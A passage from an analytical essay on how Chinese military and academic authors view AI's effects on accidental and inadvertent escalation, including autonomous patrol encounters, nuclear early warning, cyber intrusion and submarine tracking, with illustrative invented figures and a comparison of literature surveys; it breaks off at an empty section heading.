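Engineers do not have the opponent's software, so they test a weapon against a simulated opponent that behaves as they imagine the real one would. If they guess poorly, the weapon can pass every test and still behave unexpectedly in a real confrontation. Even a good guess goes out of date when the opponent updates its software. If each side has ten software versions in service, there are a hundred possible pairings, and neither side can test any of them.

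Qi finds several limits in current AI that raise the risk of a clash. One is training data that doesn't match the situations a system meets. For example, a system trained on last year's patrols may have learned that rival boats always turn away at 200 metres. If one doesn't, nothing in the training data covers that case, and Qi expects the system to fail to make the right judgement in time.

Qi also argues that mainstream AI rests on a strong assumption that decision-makers choose rationally and therefore behave in much the same way. Opponents in a war may differ greatly in what they fear and what they consider an insult. If a planning system is built to expect the other commander to weigh losses as its own side does, it may recommend a "limited" strike that the other commander would never accept as limited.

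Qi expects the environment to become less predictable as more AI-enabled systems enter it, until no system can reliably assess the situation. Each side's data predates the other side's newest machines.

Qi thinks AI-enabled war games could help stabilize relations between rivals by showing leaders the consequences of their actions. That seems right for decisions that people make slowly, such as whether to move a fleet. But for encounters between machines, the games rely on the same guess about how the opponent's system will behave as the engineer's test does.

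The two sides have a military reason not to tell each other how their systems behave. An enemy who knew that a patrol boat always turns away at 100 metres could steer the boat wherever they wanted. Each side therefore has a tactical reason to make its systems unpredictable, even though predictable behaviour would help keep encounters peaceful.

Qi worries that countries will also find it harder to exchange signals and bargain in a crisis when nobody can explain a system's choices. If one defence ministry calls the other to ask why a boat turned towards its ship, the other may truthfully reply that nobody knows, which would sound like a refusal to answer.

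Some of the Chinese authors in Bresnick's Lawfare article link the race for military AI to rushed testing, a connection his longer report left open. They write that a malfunction could then cause "uncontrolled conflict escalation". An untested system is harder for its own side to predict, and harder still for the opponent.

### Less reason to hold back

The official who spoke of a lower threshold was talking about people, not machines. Wu goes further, arguing that Russia's military AI is turning war from a last resort into something a government tries early, or even first.

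Jia and Wang count it as an advantage that AI makes uncrewed units cheaper, but cheaper craft also mean more patrols and more encounters at sea, which adds to the risk of a clash. Such craft already exist. According to OODA Loop's *Mutually Automated Destruction*, China's September 2025 parade in Beijing included several models of drone that could fly autonomously into battle alongside fighter jets.

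Qi also uses game theory to explain why restraint could weaken. Rivals who expect to keep meeting can hold back from attacking each other, because an attack today brings retaliation later. AI makes weapons more precise and efficient, and Qi thinks this can make restraint less attractive by lowering the value of future payoffs and reducing how many times the two sides expect to meet.

Qi gives no numbers, but a standard textbook game shows the effect. Suppose each side earns 3 points in every round in which both hold back. A side that strikes first earns 5 points in that round, and both sides then fight and earn 1 point in each later round. If there is always a 60 per cent chance of another round, holding back is worth 7.5 points on average and striking 6.5, so holding back is the better choice. If AI-enabled weapons make the first strike more effective, so that it earns 9 points, striking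 is worth 10.5 and becomes the better choice. Striking is also better if it still earns 5 points but the chance of another round falls to 40 per cent, because holding back is then worth 5 and striking about 5.7.

This model describes deliberate attack, so it doesn't explain an accidental collision between two autonomous boats, but it helps explain what could happen afterward. If striking first gives an advantage, the side that has just lost a boat has less reason to wait for an explanation.

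### A worked example

The following figures are invented for illustration. Nobody has published real ones for encounters of this kind.

Suppose an autonomous patrol craft has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly opening fire each time it meets a foreign vessel. Over 1,000 encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. A fleet that had three encounters a day would reach 1,000 in eleven months.

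If a human must approve each shot and stops nine in ten of the wrongful ones, the chance of a wrongful shot drops to 0.01 per cent per encounter, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 encounters drops to about 10 per cent.

How much a human officer can help depends on how much time there is to decide. With ten minutes, the officer can compare the radar track with a camera picture and call the other vessel by radio. With one minute, the officer may only have time to look at the picture. With five seconds, the officer can only press a button, and will probably press the one the software recommends.

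| Wrongful engagements the human stops | Chance per encounter | Chance of at least one in 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 7 in 10 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 5 in 10 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 2 in 10 | 0.08% | 55% |
| None | 0.1% | 63% |

After a wrongful shot, leaders on the two sides may still prevent a war. Suppose they defuse nine in ten of the incidents that get past the officer. The chance that at least one incident spreads is then only about 1 per cent in 1,000 encounters. But faster operations weaken both safeguards, because the officer and the leaders have less time to act. If each safeguard stops only half of what reaches it, the chance rises to about 22 per cent.

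The calculation assumes, unrealistically, that every encounter carries the same risk and that encounters are independent. Risk is probably higher in a crisis, when crews are tense and vessels crowd together, and a fleet's boats usually share software, including its faults. Suppose an update has a one-in-ten chance of containing a fault that causes wrongful fire in 1 per cent of encounters, and the boats otherwise never err. The average risk per encounter is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of any wrongful engagement in 1,000 encounters falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the fault is present, however, the same fleet would commit about ten wrongful engagements, which an opponent could easily mistake for a planned attack.

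The risk per encounter could also fall over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces a 2026 discussion among scholars, notes that AI's relationship to stability may change as militaries gain knowledge and experience of these systems. But a navy would need about 3,000 realistic encounters in a row without a wrongful shot to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 0.1 per cent, and it would have to start again after any update that changed the boat's behaviour.

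### Are uncrewed losses easier to forgive?

There is a reasonable argument that all this overstates the danger of autonomous systems. If a navy lost an uncrewed boat in a clash with a rival, no sailors would be killed or captured, so its government would face less public pressure and could more easily accept an apology or pretend that nothing had happened.

Neither Qi nor the Association makes this argument. The official in Allen's story started from a similar premise, that both sides would regard a drone as expendable, but drew the opposite conclusion, that each side will take more risks because it cares less.

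The argument gets some support from a collision on 14 March 2023 between a Russian Su-27 fighter and an American MQ-9 drone. The drone crashed into the Black Sea, but no war followed. *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi, 2023), a report from Tsinghua CISS, mentions the collision for a different reason, as apparent confirmation that crewed and uncrewed machines will meet more often on future battlefields. Uncrewed craft could therefore make clashes more frequent while making each one less likely to spread. No one knows the real ratio between these effects, but if the number of clashes tripled, each would have to be less than a third as likely to spread for the total risk to fall.

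The argument is also weaker when people are hurt, or when the lost craft is expensive or carries secret equipment. An autonomous boat that fires on a crewed ship may kill sailors, and their government is unlikely to care that the attacker had no crew. Leaders also need time to decide whether to forgive a loss, as they had in Washington and Moscow after the Black Sea collision. If software had retaliated within seconds of the drone's loss, there would have been a second or third exchange of fire before leaders could decide how to respond.

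## How could AI turn a conventional crisis into a nuclear one?

A government is unlikely to use nuclear weapons over a sunken patrol boat unless its leaders believe that nuclear missiles are already on their way, or that they are about to lose the ability to fire their own. Chinese authors describe several ways AI could create one of these beliefs during a conventional crisis.

Leaders may believe their missiles are about to be destroyed because of a malfunction, such as a warning of incoming missiles that don't exist. A war that followed would be accidental escalation. They may also misread something the other side did on purpose, such as mistaking an attack on a conventional radar for the start of a nuclear attack, which would be inadvertent escalation. Or they may be right, in which case firing their missiles early is a response to a real vulnerability, and everyone involved may have acted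 deliberately. Of these three cases, only the malfunction is loss of control in the strict sense.

China has declared since 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrence depends on its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. According to Alex Lewis Richter's 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, the US Department of Defense thinks China is building sensors in space and on the ground that would allow it to launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an attack but before the first warhead explodes. A country that launches on warning could start a nuclear war because of a false alarm, a risk it would avoid by waiting for an explosion.

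Chinese authors mostly discuss this risk in terms of other countries' forces. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), a European Leadership Network bibliography, found that Chinese writing on AI in nuclear command still concentrated on China's competitors. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) notes that little public information exists about AI in China's own nuclear forces. Much of the writing is also about the future. Han Hongtao's 2022 article in *National Defense Technology*, among the most detailed, said that the main nuclear powers had not yet explicitly promoted AI in their nuclear combat systems, though it could eventually enter every part of them.

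### False warnings

Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing think AI-enabled early warning makes a false alarm harder to catch. They write that many countries have already automated part of their nuclear warning and command, and that people may struggle to step in once an intelligent system has raised the alarm.

Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin, by contrast, expect people to distrust a system that can't explain its instructions. If they are right, a false alarm is less dangerous, but leaders may also ignore a true one.

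The lack of training data is an acute problem here, because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. A model would have to learn from missile tests and simulations. One Chinese observer cited in the Jamestown Foundation article expects this shortage to produce unreliable outputs in nuclear systems.

Some invented figures show why such a fault is most dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given day in peacetime is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real, and the duty officer would be right to doubt it. If leaders in a severe crisis put that chance at one in a thousand, the same alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be real.

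The second figure assumes that the system is as reliable in a crisis as in peacetime. If dispersing aircraft and unusual radio traffic cause it to raise a false alarm on one day in 100, an alarm has only a 9 per cent chance of being real. Leaders who relied on the peacetime record would be nearly certain that an attack was under way, even though the alarm was probably false.

An enemy could also cause a false alarm or prevent a true one. In a July 2021 *PLA Daily* article, Xu Lin and two co-authors warned that an adversary could mislead the other side's model by revealing or hiding information according to how the model weighs it. Other Chinese experts worry about deepfakes. For example, someone could forge a recording of a president ordering an attack and leak it to a foreign intelligence agency. If a third party made the forgery, a resulting war would be closer to an accident than to a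 misjudged threat, because neither government would have ordered the event that started it.

In the most extreme accident, a machine would launch a nuclear weapon itself. Wu, Shi and Xia list three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: better intelligence analysis, better command systems and launchers with more autonomy. They think such launchers are technically achievable, and that the obstacles are reliability, law, public morality and the military's own distrust. In an article on Russian military AI, Wu Xiaoning, Zhao Zhengrong and Bao Jiancai warn that an AI system might choose a pre-emptive nuclear strike if it identified a chance of gaining an advantage.

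There is little sign that Chinese experts want to take that risk. Su and Yuan found broad agreement among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist strategic command and that humans should make the final decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed this principle for nuclear use in November 2024. But leaving the decision to humans would not prevent the mistake in the warning-system example, because humans already make the decision there.

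### Intruders in the command system

Luo Xi 罗曦 (Luo Yi in some English-language works) published a short article on AI and nuclear war in the magazine *World Affairs* (世界知识) in 2019. Luo expected future nuclear command systems to combine AI, computer networks and nuclear weapons in a "new trinity". AI would help a command system resist and recover from a cyberattack. It would also help an attacker reach the enemy's warheads, delivery vehicles and command posts, because autonomous software could hide its own weaknesses while searching for its opponent's. Luo thought this would give the more advanced country an enormous advantage in the first round, since it might avoid retaliation altogether.

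In 2021, analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that if an AI-enabled cyberattack can paralyse a nuclear force quickly, a government has little time to detect it, work out who is responsible and issue a warning. They thought this would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially for a country that launches on warning. According to the Jamestown Foundation article, Chinese experts cite as a precedent the Bush and Obama administrations' efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme with cyberattacks.

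Cyber intrusions are hard to classify because the same software can fit all three descriptions. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, Chinese engineers might find an American program on a server that carries launch orders.

The Americans may have put the program on the nuclear server only to read messages. China's leaders can't know that, and if they escalate because they think Washington is about to cut them off from their missiles, the escalation is inadvertent. Or the Americans may have put the program on a server used by conventional forces, and it copied itself onto the nuclear one because both had the same flaw. In that case nobody ordered the intrusion, and the program was out of its owners' control. Or the program may be there to block a launch order, as the leaders fear, and they are responding to a real threat.

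Engineers examining the code would struggle to tell whether an intrusion was meant for spying or sabotage, since a program that can read messages on a server can often block them too. Chen, Ge and Song believe that combining AI with cyber operations directly increases the risk of a cyber conflict becoming a nuclear crisis. Terrorists or other third parties could also use what some Chinese authors call "smart intrusions" (智能入侵) to set nuclear powers against each other.

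AI would also help defenders find flaws before intruders do. Some Chinese authors expect a race in which each side keeps discovering weaknesses in the other's nuclear systems and repairing its own. A country might be ahead without knowing it, because an undetected intrusion looks the same as no intrusion.

### Less time to decide

Chinese authors seem to contradict each other about how AI would affect the time leaders have to make decisions. In a 2022 article on strategic stability, Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting say that using AI for surveillance and intelligence in a crisis may shorten that time. Others say that AI would give leaders more time because it can sort through incoming data faster than people can.

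A country's own AI can give its leader more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, while a rival's AI can reduce that time. An intercontinental missile takes roughly thirty minutes to arrive. If analysing the warning takes ten minutes and transmitting a launch order takes another ten, the leader has ten minutes to decide. AI that cuts the analysis to one minute gives the leader nineteen. But if the rival's AI helps it disable the command system within fifteen minutes, through a cyberattack or a precise conventional strike, the leader has only four.

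Armed forces may also use the minutes they save to act sooner. A 2022 Chinese article on US Army command systems describes the Deep Green project, which was meant to predict an opponent's next moves and offer the commander several plans. According to the article, the commander would only have to pick the best one, without attending to the details of each. The purpose was to speed up the whole cycle of observing and acting. Deep Green was a tool for army commanders, but with a similar tool for nuclear options, a leader would choose faster and understand the plans less well.

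Short decision time makes the other causes of nuclear war more dangerous but isn't a separate cause, so whether it contributes to inadvertent or accidental escalation depends on what else has gone wrong. Cai and Dai list several sources of misjudgement, including both misreadings and accidents. One side may misinterpret what the other's AI system was sent to do, which leads to inadvertent escalation. Accidents and tampering may also generate false signals, which lead to accidental escalation. False political messages spread by automated accounts could push leaders into either kind of escalation.

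### Command systems that serve both kinds of forces

Conventional and nuclear forces become entangled when they share bases, when the same missile can carry either kind of warhead, or when both depend on the same command systems. An attack on one can then look like an attack on the other. A government that believes its nuclear forces are under attack must choose between launching them and risking their destruction, a dilemma strategists call "use it or lose it".

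AI could turn a conventional crisis into a nuclear one without malfunctioning. Suppose an American planning program is used to plan strikes that disable China's conventional missiles. It ranks communications hubs by traffic and recommends striking the busiest. The program has no data showing that this hub also carries nuclear orders, and the commander who approves the strike doesn't know it either. After the strike, Beijing loses contact with its nuclear brigades. This is inadvertent escalation, because the Americans meant to fight a conventional war and didn't know they were attacking China's nuclear communications.

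Han describes a different danger to the same kind of target, in which the attacker knows what it is hitting. In Han's account, AI makes conventional precision weapons more accurate and manoeuvrable, and therefore better at destroying a nuclear force's main command and communication nodes. Zhang Yan, a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University, had already argued in 2018 that long-range conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Chinese experts call such arms "non-nuclear strategic weapons" (非核战略武器).

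China could reduce the risk of the United States striking its nuclear command system by mistake if it told Washington which hubs carry nuclear orders. But the same information would help the United States attack those hubs deliberately. Someone who shares Han's worry therefore has good reason to keep the command system obscure, although obscurity makes a mistaken strike more likely.

Yuan finds that Chinese authors have written little specifically about both entanglement and AI, so this pathway is less well documented in Chinese sources than the fear of losing the second strike. It could also start with China. According to Yuan, Chinese thinking on entanglement includes weighing the benefits and risks of pre-emptive strikes on American dual-use assets in space during a regional war, for instance over Taiwan. A Chinese commander might want to blind the satellites that guide American conventional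 weapons. If the same satellites also warned of nuclear attack, Washington could reasonably wonder why China had attacked them.

### Finding the missiles

The most developed Chinese argument is about whether nuclear forces could survive an attack. Mobile launchers are hard to destroy because they move and hide, and submarines are hard to destroy because the sea conceals them. Searching for them produces more images and sound recordings than analysts can study, but AI is good at analyzing this kind of data.

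Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, say that Washington has extended AI from conventional to nuclear weapons to keep its military superiority. As Yuan summarizes their case, American surveillance could find China's launch facilities on land and at sea, and precise conventional or nuclear weapons could then destroy them. Better warning and tracking would help missile defences stop any missiles China still managed to launch. Yuan cites a 2025 article by Yang Nan 杨楠 on American AI armaments and their strategic effects as an example of how closely Chinese analysts follow this subject.

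Han expects AI-enabled drones to attack hidden nuclear platforms as soon as they discover them, leaving a launcher no time to move. Xu and his co-authors described swarms of drones that break through layered air defences and strike first at missiles, command posts and warning systems. They called the result "unilaterally assured destruction" (单方面确保摧毁), meaning that only the victim would be destroyed, whereas under mutually assured destruction both countries know that an attacker would be destroyed in return.

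China has six Jin-class ballistic missile submarines and the United States has fourteen Ohio-class ones. Chinese analysts think that cheap uncrewed underwater vehicles could wait at the narrow passages a submarine must use and then follow it. An expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing says that researchers in China are studying the problem because the country has fewer submarines than other nuclear powers and they perform worse. But Yuan quotes a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* reporting that China itself has already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space so that it can eventually track American submarines worldwide.

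Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued in 2019 that AI can upset stability by making a country's retaliation less credible, even if it doesn't eliminate the country's ability to retaliate. The table below shows how that could happen, using invented figures for a country that has 100 single-warhead missiles and comes under attack.

| | Before AI | With AI on the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
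| Missiles the attack would destroy on the ground | 60 | 90 |
| Share of the rest that missile defences stop | 50% | 80% |
| Warheads that arrive if the country waits | 20 | 2 |
| Warheads that arrive if it launches on warning | 50 | 20 |

Launching on warning gets two and a half times as many warheads through as waiting does in the first column, and ten times as many in the second. If each missile's chance of getting through is independent of the others, the chance that no warheads arrive after waiting rises from practically zero in the first column to 13 per cent in the second.

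A leader who studied the second column might rationally respond to the country's vulnerability by planning to launch at the first reliable sign of attack, even if every machine was working as designed and under human control. The country would then depend on its warning system, so a false alarm it could once have waited out might start a war.

The country could instead build more missiles. It would need 1,000 of them to get 20 warheads through after waiting, assuming the attacker could still destroy the same share. Chinese analysts cited in the Jamestown Foundation article expect American AI to lead China to strengthen its nuclear forces, particularly by making its missiles more mobile and better at penetrating defences. Chen and Zhu fear that the resulting arms race would also push countries into deploying unsafe AI.

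In 2020, Huang Zhong, a scholar at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, described another deliberate route to nuclear use. This one doesn't require a threat to anyone's nuclear forces. A country that expects to lose an AI-enabled conventional war might use tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative in one area, while a country with a lead in AI might be more willing to threaten to use strategic ones. The stronger conventional deterrence that Jia and Wang expect would not help here, because Huang's scenario starts after deterrence has failed and one side is losing.

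### The case that AI makes retaliation more secure

Many Chinese experts doubt that AI threatens second-strike capability. Jia and Wang concluded that nuclear stability is safe. They wrote, as translated by Su and Yuan, that AI improves the search for another country's weapons in theory, but that the task is much harder in practice. Even a better search would not fundamentally change whether the weapons survive, they argued, and AI has little effect on whether the weapons get through defences.

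The physical obstacles are considerable. Drones with conventional warheads are ineffective against reinforced silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Launchers can be hidden in mountain caves. The sceptics say that nobody could deploy enough underwater vehicles against submarines to cover the necessary stretch of sea.

The two camps may differ on that last point because they are thinking of different waters. If an underwater vehicle can detect a submarine five kilometres away, it covers about 80 square kilometres, so watching a million square kilometres of ocean would take nearly 13,000 vehicles. Ten could form a line across a strait 100 kilometres wide. The sceptics' argument holds for a submarine already in the open ocean but is weaker for one that has to pass through a strait to get there.

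Although Cai and Dai warn about decision time, they expect retaliatory weapons to survive a first strike and penetrate missile defences for the foreseeable future. They conclude that no major country has a motive to strike first. Su and Yuan report that Chinese experts are generally confident that strategic stability will hold, largely because nuclear powers put so much effort into hardening, hiding and duplicating their forces. Yuan still reported the same confidence in 2026.

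AI might also reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. Han thinks that using AI to compare intelligence from many sources could help a military recognize a nuclear attack faster and more reliably. AI could also protect command networks against intrusion and jamming, and let them repair themselves after damage. Retaliation would be more certain if a network could find another route for a launch order. Leaders who trusted such a network would have less reason to launch on warning, and could wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

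The effect of better warning is more mixed. If AI cut false alarms in the earlier example from one day in 10,000 to one in 100,000, leaders in a crisis would calculate that any alarm was 99 per cent likely to be real, and would be less inclined to doubt a false one.

The sceptics are probably right that no military today can track down every launcher and submarine. AI has changed since they wrote, but the ocean is still just as large. Chen and Zhu's argument, however, depends on what leaders believe AI can do, even if they are mistaken. China cannot test whether the United States could find its missiles, and Chinese leaders would not believe an American assurance that it couldn't. A leader who wrongly thought the missiles were exposed would have as much reason to fire them early as one who was right.

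## How common are these warnings in Chinese military AI literature?

Two studies of the same Chinese academic database seem to contradict each other. Bresnick writes in Lawfare that almost every paper he reviewed that touched on AI's role in escalation predicted that the technology would make dangerous spirals harder to control. But *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a Lancaster University study in the journal *International Affairs*, reports that Chinese articles on military AI rarely express caution and overwhelmingly urge China to embrace the technology quickly.

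Both statements can be true because Bresnick's study covers only papers that discuss escalation, while the Lancaster study covers writing about military AI in general. Worry seems to be the norm among Chinese authors who consider how AI would affect a crisis, but many more probably write about what AI can do for the armed forces. Neither study includes a count of the papers that discuss escalation, so nobody can calculate the exact proportion from them.

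### A young literature

Before AI became a popular subject, Chinese officers wrote little about wars escalating out of control. CNAS (2017) describes an earlier review of three broad categories of PLA writing. The reviewers found limited research on escalation, and even less on whether PLA doctrine might cause it accidentally or inadvertently, though they noted growing interest. Lonnie Henley, an American defence intelligence officer, reached similar conclusions in 2006.

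Most Chinese writing on military AI is also recent. The Lancaster sample covers 35 years, but most of its articles come from the last seven or eight. The first dates from 1988, when Qian Xiaojiang described AI systems that help managers make decisions and urged China to study them because the United States was making rapid progress. Few others took up the subject until 2015. Interest then grew quickly, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in late 2014 to preserve America's military lead through new technology, and after AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, began beating the world's best Go players in 2016. China's national AI plan followed in 2017.

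This history helps explain the tone of the articles, since people who take up a subject because they are afraid of falling behind have an obvious reason to argue for speed. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 explains how AlphaGo works and what it could mean for military command. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that a military can make up a lag in mechanization by updating its equipment, but that a lag in intelligentization might be permanent because war may not allow time to catch up.

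The growth of this literature also makes the number of warnings a poor measure of how worried experts are. If Chinese journals published five articles on military AI one year and twenty a few years later, and one in five warned about escalation each time, the number of warnings would rise from one to four without anyone becoming more worried.

### How the researchers chose their articles

Ryan Fedasiuk did a similar study in 2020, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, for CSET, the research centre where Bresnick works. The three samples compare as follows.

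| Study | Period | Articles | Selection | Result on escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | 2016–2020 | 58 | AI and future weapons, by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities | Among the arguments about stability that authors made most often |
| Bresnick | 2020–2022 | 130, of which 59 examined most closely | AI or machine learning paired with words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" or "weapon" | A worry in almost every paper that discussed it |
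| *The US Factor* | 1988–2022 | 140 | "Intelligent" and "military" both in the title | Not counted; caution about adopting AI is rare |

Fedasiuk sorted the arguments in the 58 articles by what they implied for military capabilities and for strategic stability. On stability, the authors most often argued that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate. This is good evidence that the worry was already established before 2020, but the ranking doesn't show what share of authors held it. An argument could rank first even if it appeared in only twelve articles.

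Fedasiuk also found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they cited outdated or inaccurate projections. He compares this to the "missile gap", the Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did. Some Chinese warnings may therefore be about American weapons that are less capable than the experts think. Their fear would still matter in a crisis, but it wouldn't be good evidence of what the technology can do.

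Bresnick searched the titles and abstracts of articles in CNKI, China's largest academic database, on 30 March 2023. He removed irrelevant results by hand and read the remaining 130 articles in full. More than half of them (71) did not discuss obstacles to developing or using military AI. Most of his findings come from the other 59, which he logged in detail, so those findings over-represent authors who see problems.

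His appendix lists "nuclear weapons" as an English search term but gives the Chinese word for "deterrence" (威慑) beside it. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, it probably had little effect on his results, because he also searched for "weapon" (武器), which is part of the Chinese for "nuclear weapon" (核武器).

Bresnick told Lawfare that he spent about six months reading to check two common beliefs, including that China cares less than the United States about the risks of AI. He had heard this repeatedly from people in government and industry and was not satisfied with their reasons. His reading is good evidence against the strong form of this belief, that Chinese experts don't worry about the risks. Even a few dozen worried experts would disprove it, though they would not show that worry is typical.

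The Lancaster study used every CNKI article with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in its title. The 140 articles contain over 800,000 Chinese characters, or about 5,700 each, so most are fairly short. The study combined a review of all the articles with word counts done by software. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The study was designed to find out how the United States influences Chinese thinking about military AI, not to measure fear of escalation.

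### Same literature, different percentages

In a hypothetical set of 140 articles, 10 discuss how AI affects escalation, and 9 of those 10 warn about it. One researcher could correctly report that 90 per cent of the articles that discuss the subject contain a warning, and another that 6 per cent of all the articles do.

The 90 per cent figure is also uncertain. If those ten papers were a random sample from a larger debate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of authors who warn would run from about 55 to over 99 per cent. Bresnick doesn't say how many papers on escalation he found, and "almost every paper" would be stronger evidence if there were forty than if there were ten.

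The search words can change the result even more. *The US Factor* included only articles with "military" in the title, so it could miss articles about AI and strategic stability. Ding and Jiang's 2025 article on that subject, which focuses on American AI, appeared too late for either sample, but its title matches Bresnick's search terms and not the Lancaster ones. The Lancaster rule also excludes reassuring articles. Jia and Wang's 2020 article, which argues that nuclear stability is safe, falls within the study's period but doesn't have "military" in its title.

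To see how large this effect could be, suppose Chinese journals have published 900 articles on the uses of military AI, 5 per cent of which warn about escalation, and 100 on strategic stability, 80 per cent of which do.

| | Articles on uses | Articles on stability | Articles that warn | Share that warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything published | 900 | 100 | 125 | 12.5% |
| Search that mostly finds articles on uses | 120 | 5 | 10 | 8% |
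| Search that includes "strategic stability" | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50% |

The two searches differ by a factor of six, although neither researcher has misread anything.

The studies also mean different things by caution. The Lancaster study's example of a cautious article is by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that reforming the PLA on the basis of vague and overimaginative ideas about AI would cause "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". They worried that the PLA might waste its effort, a concern that has little to do with accidental war.

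The authors Bresnick studied fear escalation but still seem to want the technology. *The US Factor* cites Liu and Wang, who likewise acknowledge concerns about safety and reliability but consider the military use of AI a "necessary" option for armed forces everywhere. If an article in both samples took this position, Bresnick could count it as a warning and the Lancaster study as advocacy.

In his longer report, Bresnick writes that most of the scholars he cites worry about strategic stability. If "most" means at least 30 of the 59 papers, then at least 23 per cent of all 130 articles express this worry, even if the other 71 never mention it. This is only a rough estimate, because he counts scholars rather than papers and gives no total, and an author who fears an arms race doesn't necessarily fear an accident. Bresnick also found these articles partly by searching for "deterrence" and "strategic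 stability", so the figure for all Chinese writing on military AI is probably lower.

### Studies of the wider debate

Researchers who looked for the main ideas in Chinese writing, rather than for risks, found escalation much less prominent. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, compared Chinese and Russian views of AI in war. Their Chinese sources were books, academic articles, and magazine and newspaper commentary, especially from *PLA Daily*. They grouped the statements about AI in these texts into themes, then reduced those to the "core assumptions" that Chinese military thinkers seem to share.

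The research found six expectations about military AI among Chinese authors, none of which is about escalation or loss of control. Chinese authors expect robots and autonomous weapons to do more of the fighting, AI to speed up the networks that connect sensors to weapons, and armed forces to reorganize into looser groups of people and machines. They also expect each side to attack the other's ability to think and decide, and to do so in peacetime as well as in war. They believe AI will transform military power itself and give China a chance to overtake the United States.

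Puranen and Kukkola used the same method on Russian texts and found seven core assumptions, one of which was that AI affects strategic stability and deterrence. This suggests that the method can detect such concerns, even though it searches for shared beliefs about how to win wars. They conclude that Russian scholars see AI more as a threat, while Chinese scholars see it more as an opportunity. The comparison is imperfect because they deliberately added leading foreign and security policy journals to the Russian sources, and Chinese scholars also discuss stability most fully in journals of that kind.

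An article on nuclear stability can also appear in their study under another heading. For example, they cite Jia and Wang's 2020 article to support the point that autonomous weapons are cheap.

Puranen and Kukkola also found an author who expects AI to make escalation easier to manage. Pang Hongliang of the PLA's National Defense University argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons would make war less expensive and politically easier, and so lower the threshold for using force. The anonymous official in Allen's 2019 report feared this lower threshold, but Pang thought that great powers could fight limited wars mainly with robots, in deserts or at sea, where they could avoid human casualties and more easily keep the fighting limited. Bresnick's sample begins in 2020, so his claim about "almost every paper" does not cover Pang's argument.

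Pang's view depends on leaders being able to stop the robots, and on the losing side accepting defeat without bringing in crewed ships or missiles. A government with only crewed ships left to send would have to choose between conceding and risking the casualties the robots were supposed to prevent.

Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, also cited in the study, describe machines taking over command without presenting it as a danger. They divide the future of intelligentized war into three phases. In the last, at some undefined point in the distant future, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) would command whole military formations and decide for itself how to plan and conduct operations. Puranen and Kukkola report this as a forecast. A count of Chinese articles that mention AI making its own decisions in war would therefore include some by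 enthusiasts as well as warnings.

Control is more prominent in Chinese writing about ethics. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, examined official, military and academic sources and identified three principles in the debate. Chinese authors prefer ethical frameworks based on each state's sovereignty to universal ones. They insist on human control under the Party's leadership. They also use ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security.

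Escalation is not one of the three principles. The second concerns who should command AI weapons, and a military could satisfy it and still get into an accidental clash if a loyal officer under firm Party control approved a mistaken shot. The finding about ambiguity is also a reason to read the other studies carefully, since a researcher who counts phrases like "ensuring human control" as expressions of worry may be counting wording that officials or scholars deliberately kept vague.

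### Evidence from after 2022

The three samples in the first table all end in 2022 or earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and academic articles take months to write and publish, so those samples contain almost nothing about large language models. The articles are mostly about image recognition, drone swarms and older decision aids.

Recent publications can rely on Chinese sources that are several years old, so they may not reflect current opinion. *The US Factor* was published in 2025, but its newest articles are from 2022. The Chinese works cited in the Jamestown Foundation's 2025 article on AI and Chinese nuclear forces include one from 2021 and one from March 2018.

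Puranen and Kukkola's sources run to October 2024, so their study covers part of the period since ChatGPT's release. But the study describes what authors have in common and doesn't measure how often an idea appears or whether it has become more frequent. If a worry spread from 5 to 15 per cent of authors after 2022, for example, that could be an important change even if the worry didn't become a core assumption.

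Some articles, such as those by Ding and Jiang and by Wu in 2025, still discuss the subject. In a May 2026 policy brief that draws on recent Chinese work, Yuan describes generative AI as a core technology for preparing the information commanders use to make decisions. Yuan calls the brief a preliminary assessment, and it focuses on nuclear weapons, so it cannot show how common the warnings are in military writing as a whole.

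It is hard to guess which way opinion has moved. Language models make some older worries more pressing, such as officers trusting a persuasive answer they can't check, but they have also given engineers many new uses to write about. The number of warnings may therefore have risen while their share of the literature fell.

### Who wrote the articles

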